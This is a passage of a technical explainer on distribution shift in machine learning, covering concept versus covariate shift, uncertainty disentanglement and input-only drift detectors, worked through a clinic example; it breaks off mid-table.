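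A neural network also simplifies its inputs by computing features from them. Cai and colleagues trained two networks to classify land use in satellite images from before 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 onwards. They trained one in the ordinary way and the other with DANN, a method designed to produce features with the same distribution in the old and new images. Both lost accuracy, and DANN did no better overall. The researchers then divided the losses by type of shift. Although the images and labels were the same for both networks, the largest part of the ordinary network's loss came from a change in the distribution of its features, while the largest part of the DANN network's loss came from a change in the relation between features and labels. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) identifies the weakness of this kind of training, which is that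 the quantity it minimises does not reflect information that the features have lost.

### Changing correlations in the GOOD benchmark

Much of the evidence on how methods cope with "concept shift" comes from benchmarks, so it matters which description of the inputs their designers had in mind. *GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides covariate and concept versions of 11 datasets of graphs (networks of nodes and links, such as molecules or citations). One dataset contains coloured handwritten digits converted into graphs. In the covariate version, the training digits have five colours and the test digits have a different one. In the concept version, each of ten colours is strongly tied to one digit in training but to none in the test.

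| Version of the coloured digits | Accuracy on cases like the training data | Accuracy on the shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 77.3% | – |
| Covariate | 78.0% | 28.6% |
| Concept | 90.0% | 42.9% |

These figures are for ordinary training. In the concept version, the model evidently used colour as a clue, which raised its accuracy until colour stopped predicting the label.

Under the benchmark's formal definition, concept shift is always pure. But Gui and colleagues also assume that part of each input, here the shape of the digit, fully determines the label. Colour therefore adds no information once the shape is known, and P(Y|X) is the same in training and in the test. The change is in how often each shape appears in each colour, which is part of P(X). Under that assumption, the "concept" version is a covariate shift. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that P(X) must change but keep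 the name for simplicity. The relation between the label and colour alone does change, so the model faces a concept shift to the extent that it relies on colour.

The assumption won't hold everywhere. If the conversion into graphs leaves some digits ambiguous, colour is a legitimate clue to their labels and P(Y|X) does change. The researchers could not recolour a molecule or a sentence, so for the real-world datasets they selected cases with probabilities that depended on both the label and a feature such as sentence length. As with the Amazon reviews, selecting by label changes P(Y|X) for any sentence that people could disagree about, even given the full input. The benchmark therefore groups both kinds of shift under one name.

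Its comparison between unfamiliar features and broken correlations is still informative, because it shows that a method can help with the second but not the first, whatever the two are called. One method, DIR, tries to isolate the part of a graph that causes the label. On a dataset of molecules that may inhibit HIV, split by size, DIR scored 72.6 in the concept version, against 63.3 for ordinary training. In the covariate version it scored 57.1, against 59.9 for ordinary training.

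### Inputs that never occurred in training

An operator could turn any concept shift into a covariate shift by adding the date to the inputs. P(ill|high, last year) and P(ill|high, this year) are then separate quantities, so a difference between them does not mean that either has changed. But this year's patients are then inputs that never occurred in training, so the old data contain nothing about them. Tasche notes that his formal definition of covariate shift includes every new distribution that lies wholly outside the training data. He sets such cases aside because a model could not learn the relation from any amount of training data.

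For a less artificial case, suppose the clinic buys a machine that can also give a "very high" reading. One patient in ten gets this reading, and 80% of them are ill. We can't say whether P(ill|very high) has changed since training, because the training data had no patients with that reading and the old value would be 0/0.

Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that this problem comes from the definition, so more data would not solve it. In probability theory, P(ill|x) is any function that gives the correct probability of illness when averaged over each region of inputs, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. A region that never occurs has weight zero, so P(ill|x) can equal any number c between 0 and 1 throughout that region and still meet the definition. The region does have weight among the new inputs, so the average of P(ill|x)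 over them depends on the choice of c.

Chen and Xia call that average "arbitrary", but its possible range is only as wide as the share of new inputs outside the training support. At the clinic, the very high readings would contribute 0 to the average change in the chance of illness if c = 0.8, and 0.08 if c = 0. The choice of c doesn't affect the comparison for high and low readings, which occurred in both periods.

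The lemma concerns what a distribution determines. If someone wrote down the old rule for labelling patients and it covers very high readings, an operator can apply it to the new patients and see whether the answers differ, but an operator who has only the old cases can't do this. Chen and Xia do something similar in a simulation, where they know both labelling rules and can evaluate them anywhere.

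One response is to compare label probabilities only where old and new inputs overlap, as Cai and colleagues do. Chen and Xia want a figure that covers all the inputs, so they compare each new input with old inputs that resemble it:

1. Choose a distance between inputs.
2. Pair the old inputs with the new ones so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. This is optimal transport, which treats one distribution as a pile of earth and finds the cheapest way to move it into the shape of the other. An added penalty, with weight β, discourages pairings that are far from random. It makes the best pairing unique and gives the method its name, entropic optimal transport.
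3. Take the minimised total, distance plus penalty, as the size of the covariate shift, Scov.
4. In each pair, compare the label probabilities of the old input in training with those of the new input in use. With two labels, this is the difference in the chance of illness.
5. Average these differences over all the pairs. The result, Scpt, is their measure of concept shift.

The method does not require the training value of P(ill|very high), because the old member of every pair comes from the training distribution. If the old and new inputs have the same distribution and β is zero, each input is paired with itself and Scpt is the ordinary average change in the label probabilities.

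Chen and Xia use the two quantities to limit the model's error in use:

error in use ≤ error in training + Lh L′ Scov + L Scpt

Lh is the most that the model's output can change per unit of distance between inputs. L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the label, and L′ is the most it can change per unit of change in the prediction. Both are 1 if the loss is the absolute difference between the label and the prediction. The inequality holds because, when each old case is replaced with its new partner, the prediction changes by at most Lh times the distance between the two inputs, and the loss also changes with the label. Averaging over the pairs gives the last two terms.

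### What the pairing measures

Scpt measures less than a reader would expect from the name "concept shift", even on inputs that occurred in training. The table compares the doctors' extra referrals with the wider definition of illness, using the clinic's two readings, with a distance of 1 between low and high and β close to zero. The model's error is the average difference between its probability and the label, which is 1 for ill and 0 for well.

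| Quantity | No change | More referrals | Wider definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scov | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Scpt | 0 | 0.067 | 0.090 |
| Scpt as estimated from individual labels | 0.140 | 0.205 | 0.170 |
| Model's error in use | 0.140 | 0.227 | 0.170 |
| Upper limit on that error | 0.140 | 0.274 | 0.230 |

After the extra referrals, the chance of illness for each reading is the same as before. But 21% of the old cases, all with low readings, are now paired with cases that have high readings, and the chance of illness differs by 0.32 between low and high readings. This produces a "concept shift" of 0.21 × 0.32 = 0.067. The upper limit on the error is correct in every column, but it doesn't distinguish a change in the relation between readings and illness from a change in the readings alone.

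The third row comes from the estimator in DataShifts, Chen and Xia's algorithm for applying the theory to samples. The estimator compares the actual labels in each pair because the label probabilities are unknown, so it needs labels for the new data. Two patients with the same one-in-three chance of illness have different labels 44% of the time, which is why the estimate is 0.140 even when nothing has changed. At the clinic, the estimator also ranks the two events in the wrong order.

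Chen and Xia prove that this bias disappears if each input determines its label, and that it is otherwise limited by how unpredictable the labels are. In a simulation with a true shift of 1, the estimate was too high by 0.14 when the label noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, by 0.49 when it was 1 and by 1.45 when it was 2. They also correct a separate bias in Scov, which arises because samples with many variables lie far apart even if they come from the same distribution. DataShifts splits each sample in half, measures the distance between the halves and subtracts it, in squared form, from the distance between the old and new samples.

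They tested the error limit on three datasets:

- The first, from a public competition, covers 9,000 enzyme mutations in 180 families. The task is to predict the temperature at which each enzyme loses its structure. They trained on the 60 families that were easiest to fit and tested on each of the other 120. The limit generally lay just above the actual error.
- ColoredMNIST consists of 70,000 coloured digits with two labels. The limit followed the test error as training went on, and two methods that reduce the distance between old and new features lowered both.
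- PACS has 9,991 pictures of objects in different styles, such as photographs and sketches. Here the limit was much looser but rose and fell with the error.

These results support the limit as a guide to how a model will perform. They give weaker support to Chen and Xia's claim that a large concept shift between families caused the failure to generalise in the enzyme competition. Two families that followed the same relation would also have a high Scpt if their mutations lay far apart in the input space, as the clinic's extra referrals did on a small scale. Scpt alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

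### The choice of distance

All of this depends on the distance chosen in the first step. Suppose the clinic records age and now sees a 70-year-old with a high reading, when all its old patients with high readings were about 50. This patient might be paired with a 50-year-old with a high reading or a 70-year-old with a low one, depending on whether 20 years count for more than the gap between low and high readings. The 50-year-old might have a one-in-three chance of illness and the 70-year-old a one-in-a-hundred chance. The measured concept shift would then depend on the units the clinic uses for age.

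For images, Chen and Xia measure distance between the network's features, so the measured shift between two fixed datasets can change as the network trains. When they raised β from 0.001 to 0.2 on ColoredMNIST, their estimate of Scpt rose only from 1.446 to 1.490. The estimate is therefore stable when the distance is fixed, but this test doesn't show how much it would change under another distance.

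The measure can be more informative if we assume that, under an unchanged relation, the chance of illness differs by at most K per unit of distance. Scpt then can't exceed K times the average distance within pairs unless the relation has changed. For the extra referrals, Scpt just reaches this limit with K = 0.32, the difference between the clinic's low and high readings. For the wider definition, Scpt exceeds the limit for any K, because each patient has the same reading as their partner, so the average distance is zero.

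For very high readings, whether we can conclude that the relation changed depends on K. If these readings lie one unit above high readings and K is 0.32, at most 65% of these patients should be ill, so the observed 80% would mean that the relation had changed. If K is 0.5, up to 83% could be ill, so 80% would be consistent with no change. We can't use the old data to choose between these values, because K has to hold for very high readings and the old data contain none.

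The distinction between covariate shift and concept shift is therefore exact once the inputs are stated, over the region where both the old and the new distributions have support. The wider definition of illness meets both conditions. Recording age turned the change into a covariate shift when the retirement home opened, but it would not do so here if the authorities widened the definition in the same way for all ages. Anyone who claims that "the concept has shifted" needs to state which inputs they mean, because a colleague who records one more variable may correctly deny it.

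## Novelty, ambiguity and change of definition

A very high reading from the clinic's new machine can raise three separate worries. No training patient had such a reading. The training data may not settle whether such patients are ill. And the medical authorities may have changed what counts as illness since the clinic trained its model. These problems often arrive together, so it is easy to mistake one for another, but each can occur alone:

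- An input is novel if it has low or zero density under the training distribution. Checking this takes only a comparison with the training inputs, and labels play no part.
- An input is ambiguous if rules that fit the training data about equally well give it different labels. This depends on the training inputs, their labels and the set of rules one is prepared to consider.
- A change of definition alters the rule that gives an input its correct label. To establish it, one needs the rule itself, or labels that follow it, from two different times.

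Suppose the clinic's test gives a number, and the model predicts "ill" above a cut-off and "well" below it. In training, readings were spread evenly from 0 to 10. Among 20 training patients, the highest reading of a well patient was 5.2 and the lowest reading of an ill patient was 5.8, so every cut-off between 5.2 and 5.8 fits their data perfectly.

| Reading | Novel? | Ambiguous? | Definition changed? |
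|---|---|---|---|
| 15, from a machine with a wider range | Yes | No, every cut-off that fits gives "ill" | No |
| 5.5 | No, it is as common as any other reading | Yes, some cut-offs that fit give "ill" and some "well" | No |
| 4, after the authorities lower the official cut-off to 3 | No | No, every cut-off that fits gives "well" | Yes |

The reading of 15 is unambiguous because the clinic considers only cut-offs. If the clinic also allowed rules such as "ill between 5.5 and 12", that reading would become ambiguous, even though no patient or label had changed. All the cut-offs that fit the old data give the reading of 4 the same label, and after the change that label is wrong.

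A change of definition is also narrower than concept shift. The epidemic, for example, caused a concept shift but did not change the definition of illness.

### An ambiguity that covariate shift exposes

*On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in an appendix with three possible inputs. Half of the training cases are the number 1 with label 0, and the other half are the number 2 with label 1. One rule that fits these cases gives label 1 if the input is at least 2, and another gives label 1 only if the input equals 2. Later the number 3 appears with label 1, and each number makes up a third of the cases.

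| Input | Correct label | Rule "x is at least 2" | Rule "x equals 2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 (only in use) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both rules have an error of zero in training. In use, the first still has an error of zero and the second is wrong a third of the time. (The paper prints the second rule as "x is not 2". This must be a slip, since that rule would get both training inputs wrong and the proof needs one that gets both right.)

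If "x is at least 2" was the correct rule all along, the arrival of the number 3 is a covariate shift. The ambiguity already existed. Anyone who had written down both rules could have worked out that they disagree about 3, but the disagreement had no consequences until a 3 arrived. An operator will now lose accuracy only if their training program happened to settle on the other rule, which is a matter of luck because the training data gave no reason to prefer either one.

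Small changes to the example show how the notions differ. If the new number were 0 instead of 3, both rules would give it label 0, so it would be novel but not ambiguous between these two rules. If someone redefined the labels so that 2 now had label 0, both rules would give 2 the same wrong label, so comparing them would not reveal the change.

The remedies also differ. One correct label for a 3 eliminates one of the two rules. After a redefinition, the old labels for 2 are out of date, and collecting more of them would only make the model more confident in the wrong answer.

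Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, uses the term "model splintering" for a wider group of problems. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, describes it as a shift in features or concepts as the world changes. The proposed remedy, concept extrapolation, is the ability to extend a concept safely from the context in which it was defined to a more general one. In one of Armstrong's examples, every training object is either red and smooth or blue and furry, and then a red, furry object appears. Counting red objects and counting smooth ones gave the same total in training but now give different totals, just as the two rules above give different answers for the number 3. In an interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he puts such cases on a continuum. One end has questions with obvious answers, such as whether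 a car in a new colour is still a car. The other end has changes of ontology, the basic categories used to describe the world, where it may be unclear even to people what an old concept should now cover. The continuum suits Armstrong's purpose, which is to decide how a concept should apply in new situations. It is less helpful for choosing a detector, because it combines ambiguity, which can be looked for in the old data, with changes of meaning that may not show up in that data at all.

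### How far good rules can disagree on familiar inputs

The number 3 could divide the two rules because it never occurred in training. On inputs that did occur, rules that fit well cannot disagree often. Take two rules, f and g, each of which is wrong on at most a share e of cases from the training distribution. Whenever f and g give different labels, at most one of them can match the correct label, so at least one is wrong. Therefore

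P(f and g disagree) ≤ P(f is wrong) + P(g is wrong) ≤ 2e

With two possible labels, the share of cases on which two rules disagree equals the sum of their error rates minus twice the share that both get wrong. In the clinic's original data, where readings are either high or low, a rule that calls everybody well is wrong for the 10% of patients who are ill. A rule that calls only patients with high readings ill is wrong for the 18% who are well with a high reading and the 1% who are ill with a low one, or 19% in total. Both rules get that 1% wrong, so they disagree on 10 + 19 − 2 = 27% of patients, which is everyone with a high reading.

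The limit of 2e holds however noisy the labels are, but it applies only to the training distribution. If a covariate shift makes some inputs up to ten times as common, the limit rises to 20e, so two rules that were each wrong 1% of the time could disagree on 20% of new cases. There is no limit for inputs outside the training support. If every new input were a 3, the two rules in the example would disagree every time.

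When both rules fit the training distribution perfectly, e is zero, and the region where they disagree has zero probability in training. With unlimited noise-free data, ambiguity between such rules can therefore exist only where the training distribution had no mass. This partly justifies using novelty as a warning of ambiguity, although a novel input is not necessarily ambiguous, as the reading of 15 showed.

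### What leaves familiar inputs ambiguous

A rule that fits a finite training set perfectly can still be wrong on part of the distribution. With 20 patients, any cut-off between 5.2 and 5.8 fits, which leaves 6% of readings ambiguous. With 2,000 patients, the range would typically be about 0.01 wide and leave 0.1% ambiguous.

A similar calculation works for any short list of rules drawn up in advance. If a rule is wrong on more than 1% of cases, its chance of getting 1,000 independent training cases all right is below 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If the list has 1,000 rules, the chance that any such rule gets them all right is below 4.4%. Otherwise, every rule that fits all the training cases is wrong on at most 1% of cases, so any two of these rules disagree on at most 2%. Neural networks can represent so many rules that this calculation gives no useful limit for them.

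Noisy labels increase the amount of data needed for a precise estimate. In a clinic with 100 patients, about 27 would have high readings, and 9 of those 27 would be ill. The estimated chance of illness given a high reading would be one in three, with a standard error of 9 percentage points, so true chances of 20% and 50% are both compatible with the data. With 10,000 patients, the standard error would fall to 0.9 points.

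Coarse features leave an ambiguity that more data of the same kind cannot remove. Before the retirement home opened, young patients with high readings had a 20% chance of illness and old ones had a 60% chance, which averaged out at one in three. The average would have been the same if both groups had a one-in-three chance, so a clinic that records only readings cannot tell these two rules apart. The rules made the same prediction for a high reading until the mix of ages changed. The first then implied a 47% chance of illness, while the second still implied 33%.

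### Ambiguity and label noise

Label noise means that identical inputs have different labels. For example, if one in three patients with a high reading is ill, data from a million more patients would only confirm this proportion. Ambiguity means that the data do not determine the proportion. Researchers call label noise "aleatoric uncertainty" and uncertainty that more data or a better model could remove "epistemic uncertainty". Epistemic uncertainty is broader than ambiguity because many researchers also include errors from an overly simple or badly trained model.

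Two labels can tie even when their probabilities are unambiguous. If exactly half the patients with high readings were ill, the rules "high means ill" and "high means well" would be wrong equally often, even with unlimited data. But that data would establish the 50% chance precisely, and every rule that predicted probabilities well would agree on it. When labels are noisy, comparing predicted probabilities is therefore a better way to look for ambiguity than comparing predicted labels.

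A single predicted probability can't show which kind of uncertainty is present. Suppose two models fit the clinic's data equally well. For one patient, both predict a 50% chance of illness. For another, one predicts 0% and the other 100%. The average prediction is 50% for each patient, but the first case looks like noise and the second is ambiguity. *Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) cites a general proof that no function of the predictive distribution P(Y|X) can distinguish the two.

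A common way to separate them uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. With two labels it runs from 0 bits, when one label is certain, to 1 bit, when both are equally likely. The formula is

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the separate predictions + disagreement

The average entropy estimates the noise, and the last term, which information theorists call mutual information, estimates the epistemic uncertainty. For the first patient the formula gives 1 = 1 + 0, and for the second 1 = 0 + 1.

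The formula can fail when the models all lack the same information. Suppose several models have no information about very high readings and all give a 50% chance of illness. The noise estimate is then 1 bit, the highest possible value, which forces the disagreement to be zero. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) points out that the sum of the two terms has a fixed maximum, so they can never both be high for the same input. An unfamiliar, badly blurred photograph might warrant high values for both.

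### Unclear digits and unfamiliar objects

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues report an influential experiment on separating the two kinds of uncertainty. They built a dataset, Dirty-MNIST, by mixing ordinary handwritten digits with digits that have several plausible labels, such as a scrawl between two numerals. They call the scrawls "ambiguous", but in the terms used here these are label noise, because more training data would not make them clearer. For unfamiliar inputs they used Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

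The entropy of an ordinary classifier's predictions was high for the unclear digits and low for the clear ones. For clothing it could take any value, so it could not tell a shoe from a badly written 4. The researchers therefore added a second measurement. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a classifier designed to preserve differences between images when it converts them into features. This uses spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances, together with connections that let information skip layers.
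2. Fit a bell curve in many dimensions to the features of each class of training images.
3. For a new image, add up the densities under these curves, weighted by how common each class is. If the total is low, treat the image as unfamiliar and distrust the predicted label.
4. If the total is high, use the entropy of the predictions to decide whether the image is clear or unclear.

The density separated clothing from digits but not clear digits from unclear ones, so both measurements were necessary. The first step also mattered, because two older network designs without these properties mapped some clothing to the same features as digits. Clothing and digits then overlapped in density, and the evidence of novelty was lost before it could be measured.

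The researchers also tested whether the distinction was useful for active learning, in which a program chooses which cases people should label next. The program chose from 1,000 ordinary digits mixed with 60,000 unclear ones. When it chose images with low density, test accuracy reached 70% after 240 labels. Accuracy never exceeded about 50% when it chose images with high entropy, because it used labels on unclear digits that did little to improve the classifier.

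These results are good evidence that novelty and label noise need different measurements, but weaker evidence about ambiguity. Mukhoti and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as a quantity that is high for an unseen input and falls once that input joins the training set. Feature density meets this definition almost automatically, but it doesn't measure whether the rules that fit the data give an input different labels. It would flag the reading of 15, which all the cut-offs gave the same label, and miss the reading of 5.5, which they labelled differently. Neither density nor entropy would detect a change of definition. If people began to read a particular shape as a 1 instead of a 7, the trained network would still compute the same density and entropy for it.

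### Whether the estimates separate in practice

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) reports the first large test. It compares 19 methods on photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and from the smaller CIFAR-10. Twelve of the methods produce a range of predictions for each image, so the entropy formula can split their uncertainty into two estimates. If the split worked, an image could easily score high on one estimate and low on the other. On ImageNet, however, the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods.

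Some correlation is legitimate because ImageNet contains relatively few images with unclear labels, so models also have less experience of them. The researchers estimated that this could account for a correlation of at most 0.45.

Pairing two measurements that were only weakly correlated (0.15) gave much better separation. One was the entropy of an ordinary classifier. The other was Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes, allowing for how much each feature normally varies. The distance was also unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about an image, while the other methods had a correlation of roughly 0.4 with that disagreement.

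Their test of epistemic uncertainty measured how well each method told corrupted photographs from the originals. They used AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random corrupted image above a random original, where 0.5 is chance. Mahalanobis distance did best, but it was the only method trained on these corruptions, and its advantage disappeared when they became one step more severe. The density method of Mukhoti and colleagues came last with 0.675, although it had scored about 0.98 when its inventors tested whether it could tell CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers. A method that is good at detecting unfamiliar kinds of object may therefore be poor at detecting degraded pictures of familiar ones, although both are novel.

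The two estimates can also be highly correlated outside image classification. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 91% for one of its models.

De Jong and colleagues argue that a correlation between estimates of noise and of missing knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) does not by itself prove that the estimates are faulty. If images that are hard to make out also tend to be of rare kinds, accurate estimates of both will rise together. They therefore varied one source of uncertainty at a time. In one experiment they trained models on between 1% and 100% of the available data, which should change the epistemic estimate but not the noise estimate. In another they scrambled a growing share of the training labels, which should do the reverse.

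On CIFAR-10, the noise estimate rose as the training set grew, although it should have stayed level. The results on ImageNet were mixed. For an ensemble (a group of networks trained separately on the same data), the epistemic estimate had a correlation of only 0.015 with errors caused by scrambled labels, but the noise estimate had an absolute correlation of 0.947 with errors caused by a shortage of data. Disagreement within the ensemble was therefore a fairly specific sign of missing data, but the noise estimate was not specific to noise.

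That success depended on training the networks from scratch. When the researchers started three networks from the same pretrained weights, the networks hardly disagreed, and each estimate responded strongly to the wrong source of uncertainty. The researchers suggest this may be why Mucsányi and colleagues got different results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, since only their ImageNet model was pretrained. The researchers' own experiments are limited because they measured averages over whole datasets, not whether the estimates were right for individual images.

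If ensembles don't measure noise well, a model may need to learn about it from people. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes a text classifier with a separate component trained on disagreement between human annotators. Removing that component cut the correlation between the model's noise estimate and its human benchmark from 0.785 to 0.356, but left the estimate of epistemic uncertainty as good as before. That estimate depended on variety within the ensemble, and five diverse members did better than fifteen identical ones.

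In all these tests, nobody knows how much ambiguity a photograph or a text really has. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, avoided this problem by constructing the labels themselves. They kept the inputs of 13 real datasets, drew a random function from a known distribution to generate a numerical label for each input, and added a known amount of noise. They could then calculate which functions remained plausible after any given training sample and how widely those functions differed at each input, which is the numerical counterpart of ambiguity.

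The true spread and the true noise had an average correlation of 0.42, so even perfect estimates would have been correlated. For most of the methods tested, the correlation between the estimates was not much higher than this. For ordinary ensembles it was slightly lower, and only one method exceeded 0.42 by more than 0.15. The problem therefore looks less severe than it did in 2024, although the new benchmark tests predictions of numbers from tables of data, which may be easier than working with photographs.

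The result was less favourable when the target also included the model's own error, the gap between its prediction and the average of the plausible functions. For most methods, the estimates then had clearly more in common than the true quantities did. When similar models in an ensemble agree on a wrong answer, the disagreement between them understates how unreliable the ensemble is.

Wizgall and colleagues also used wine to test how far novelty can stand in for epistemic uncertainty. They trained models on chemical measurements of white wines and checked whether each model's epistemic estimate was higher for red wines. Red wines as a group lie far from white ones, and Mahalanobis distance alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers then selected red and white wines equally far from the training data. The red ones still had unusual combinations of measurements, and the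 plausible functions' predictions differed more for them than for the white ones.

| Measurement | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, wines at matched distances |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Variational latent Gaussian process | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| Classifier trained on both red and white wines | 0.997 | 0.954 |

The last row shows that the measurements still contained enough information to identify the red wines. Distance failed to capture most of that information, and the ensemble captured only some of it. The Gaussian process, a model that predicts from the similarity between inputs, was one of the two best methods at tracking the true uncertainty among white wines, yet its uncertainty estimate hardly rose for the matched red wines. A method that estimated uncertainty well on familiar inputs could still fail to detect new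 combinations of familiar measurements.

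## What unlabelled inputs can and cannot show

The novelty and uncertainty estimates described so far score one input at a time. An operator can also compare a batch of recent inputs with older ones, which may reveal a change that no single input would. One high reading at the clinic is normal, but 48 high readings among 100 patients would be unusual, because the training data had 27 per 100. A method that raises an alarm from unlabelled inputs alone is called an input-only detector.

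### Three ways to compare old and new inputs

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two batches by how similar their members are. The user first chooses a kernel, a function k that is large when two inputs are alike. With x and x′ for two old inputs and z and z′ for two new ones,

MMD² = average k(x,x′) + average k(z,z′) − 2 × average k(x,z)

If both batches come from the same distribution, an old input resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and the terms cancel. In the clinic example, let k be 1 if two patients have the same reading and 0 otherwise. After the doctors send more patients with high readings, MMD² is 0.6058 + 0.5008 − 2 × 0.5092 = 0.0882. After the definition of illness is widened, MMD² is zero, because the readings have the same distribution as before.

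The MMD between two real batches is rarely exactly zero, even if nothing has changed. To find out how large it can get by chance, the detector pools the two batches, divides the pool at random into two new ones, recalculates MMD, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. It raises an alarm if the original value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, so about 5% of tests on unchanged data produce a false alarm. For many common kernels, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the test can detect any change in the distribution of inputs, given enough data.

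The Discriminative Drift Detector (D3) turns the comparison into a classification problem. It is one of ten detectors that Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) review in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors*, and it works as follows:

1. Keep one window of older inputs and one of recent inputs.
2. Mark each input "old" or "new". These marks record only when an input arrived, so the detector needs no diagnoses or other true labels.
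3. Train a simple classifier on some of the inputs to tell old from new, and test it on the rest.
4. If its performance exceeds a set threshold, raise an alarm and start collecting again.

At the clinic, the best classifier calls every high reading new and every low reading old. After the change in referrals, it correctly classifies 48% of the new patients and 73% of the old ones, an average of 60.5%. After the change of definition, no classifier can average better than 50%. The type of classifier also matters. D3, as originally proposed, uses linear classifiers, whose score can only rise steadily or fall steadily as a measurement increases. If new readings spread out in both directions around the same average, such a score doesn't separate them well from the old ones, and D3 may miss the change.

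Both methods need a date at which to split the data. Suppose the share of high readings alternates between 20% and 34% from month to month. The first and second halves of the year both average 27%, so comparing them finds no drift. In 2020 Hinder and colleagues avoided the split by treating drift as statistical dependence between data and time. If the distribution of readings never changes, the date of a patient's visit gives no information about the reading, and P(X,T) = P(X)P(T), where X is the reading and T is the time. Any drift in the inputs breaks this equation. Their detector measures whether similar inputs also tend to arrive at similar times, then shuffles the time stamps to estimate how strong that tendency would be by chance. It usually needs more data than a comparison of two windows, because it assumes little about the form of the drift.

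Concept shift is also a dependence on time, but of the label given the input. After the clinic's definition changes, a patient with a high reading is more likely to count as ill than an earlier patient with the same reading, even though the distribution of readings has not changed. A test for dependence between inputs and time does not check whether the label for a given input changes over time.

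Many simpler detectors test each measurement separately, or monitor only a summary such as the model's average confidence, so they can miss changes in the inputs too. If high blood pressure used to occur mostly in heavy patients and now occurs mostly in light ones, blood pressure and weight may each have the same distribution as before.

### The impossibility argument

The case against detecting a change of meaning from inputs alone has three premises:

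1. The detector's alarm depends only on the inputs and on things fixed in advance, such as a trained model, the old labels or a list of random numbers.
2. The joint distribution of the whole series of inputs is the same after the change as before.
3. Nothing links P(X) to P(Y|X), so one can change without the other.

The first two premises are enough to prove that the detector's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. The alarm depends only on the inputs, and the inputs have the same distribution before and after the change, so the alarm has the same probability before and after. The third premise is why an operator has to worry about such cases. If every change of meaning also changed the input distribution, the second premise could never hold during one.

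Suppose the clinic knows from a large training set that P(high) is 0.27, and it raises an alarm if at least 13 of its next 31 patients have high readings. If nothing has changed, the chance of an alarm is about 5%. If P(high) has risen to 0.48, the chance is 80%. If only the definition of illness has changed, the chance is still about 5%. The new definition would not make an alarm more likely even if the clinic examined a million readings, with a cut-off to match.

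The same reasoning gives a limit when the inputs do change. Let δ be the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of a series of inputs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. "The detector raises an alarm" is one such event, so

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + δ

Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proves a version of this limit for detectors that use scores computed from the inputs, such as estimates of how wrong a model is likely to be. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of unchanged periods that cause no alarm, cannot exceed (1 + δ)/2. A more sophisticated score doesn't raise the limit, because computing a score can discard information about the inputs but cannot add any. Sanderink notes that the distinction was already familiar from research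 on data streams.

| Number of readings | δ, more referrals | Best balanced accuracy, more referrals | δ, wider definition | Best balanced accuracy, wider definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.605 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 31 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.5 |

More data helps by increasing δ, but it can't increase δ if each additional reading has the same distribution as before, whatever the earlier readings were.

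That condition is stricter than an unchanged P(high). Suppose the clinic begins to see married couples, one partner right after the other, and both partners always have the same reading. P(high) could remain 0.27, but the readings of two unrelated patients match only 61% of the time, so a detector that compared neighbouring readings would detect the change. The second premise therefore covers the order and timing of the inputs and the relations between them. The argument also covers methods that track a quantity over many months, if the whole history has the same distribution as before.

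### When labels enter by another route

The first premise is easy to break by accident. If the clinic retrains its model every month on recent diagnoses, the model's predictions for high readings will rise after the definition changes. A monitor that plots the average prediction may then raise an alarm, even though it receives no labels directly. That alarm depends on the diagnoses used in retraining, so it cannot come before them.

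Something similar happens when an operator records a consequence of the label. If doctors treat everyone who counts as ill, the clinic will treat 190 patients per 1,000 after the definition widens, up from 100. Its pharmacy could notice the change before anyone had compiled the diagnoses. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) lists comparable signals for lenders and payment companies, including rejection rates, the volume of manual reviews and early signs of how a loan or payment will turn out. These signals are valuable because they depend partly on the outcome, which is also why the argument doesn't cover them. They can also change for other reasons. A drug shortage, for example, would reduce the number of patients treated even if the same people were ill.

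The premise also holds for disagreement between fixed models, which the next section covers. Each model's prediction depends only on the input, so whether two models disagree also depends only on the input.

### When a change of meaning alters the inputs

The second premise often fails in practice, because concept shift and a change in the inputs can have the same cause. Boracchi and Ditzler (2015) say only that the distribution of unlabelled data may or may not change under real drift. Counts for 1,000 patients show what decides this at the clinic:

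| Event | High reading, ill | High reading, well | All high readings | Low reading, ill | Low reading, well | All low readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 90 | 180 | 270 | 10 | 720 | 730 |
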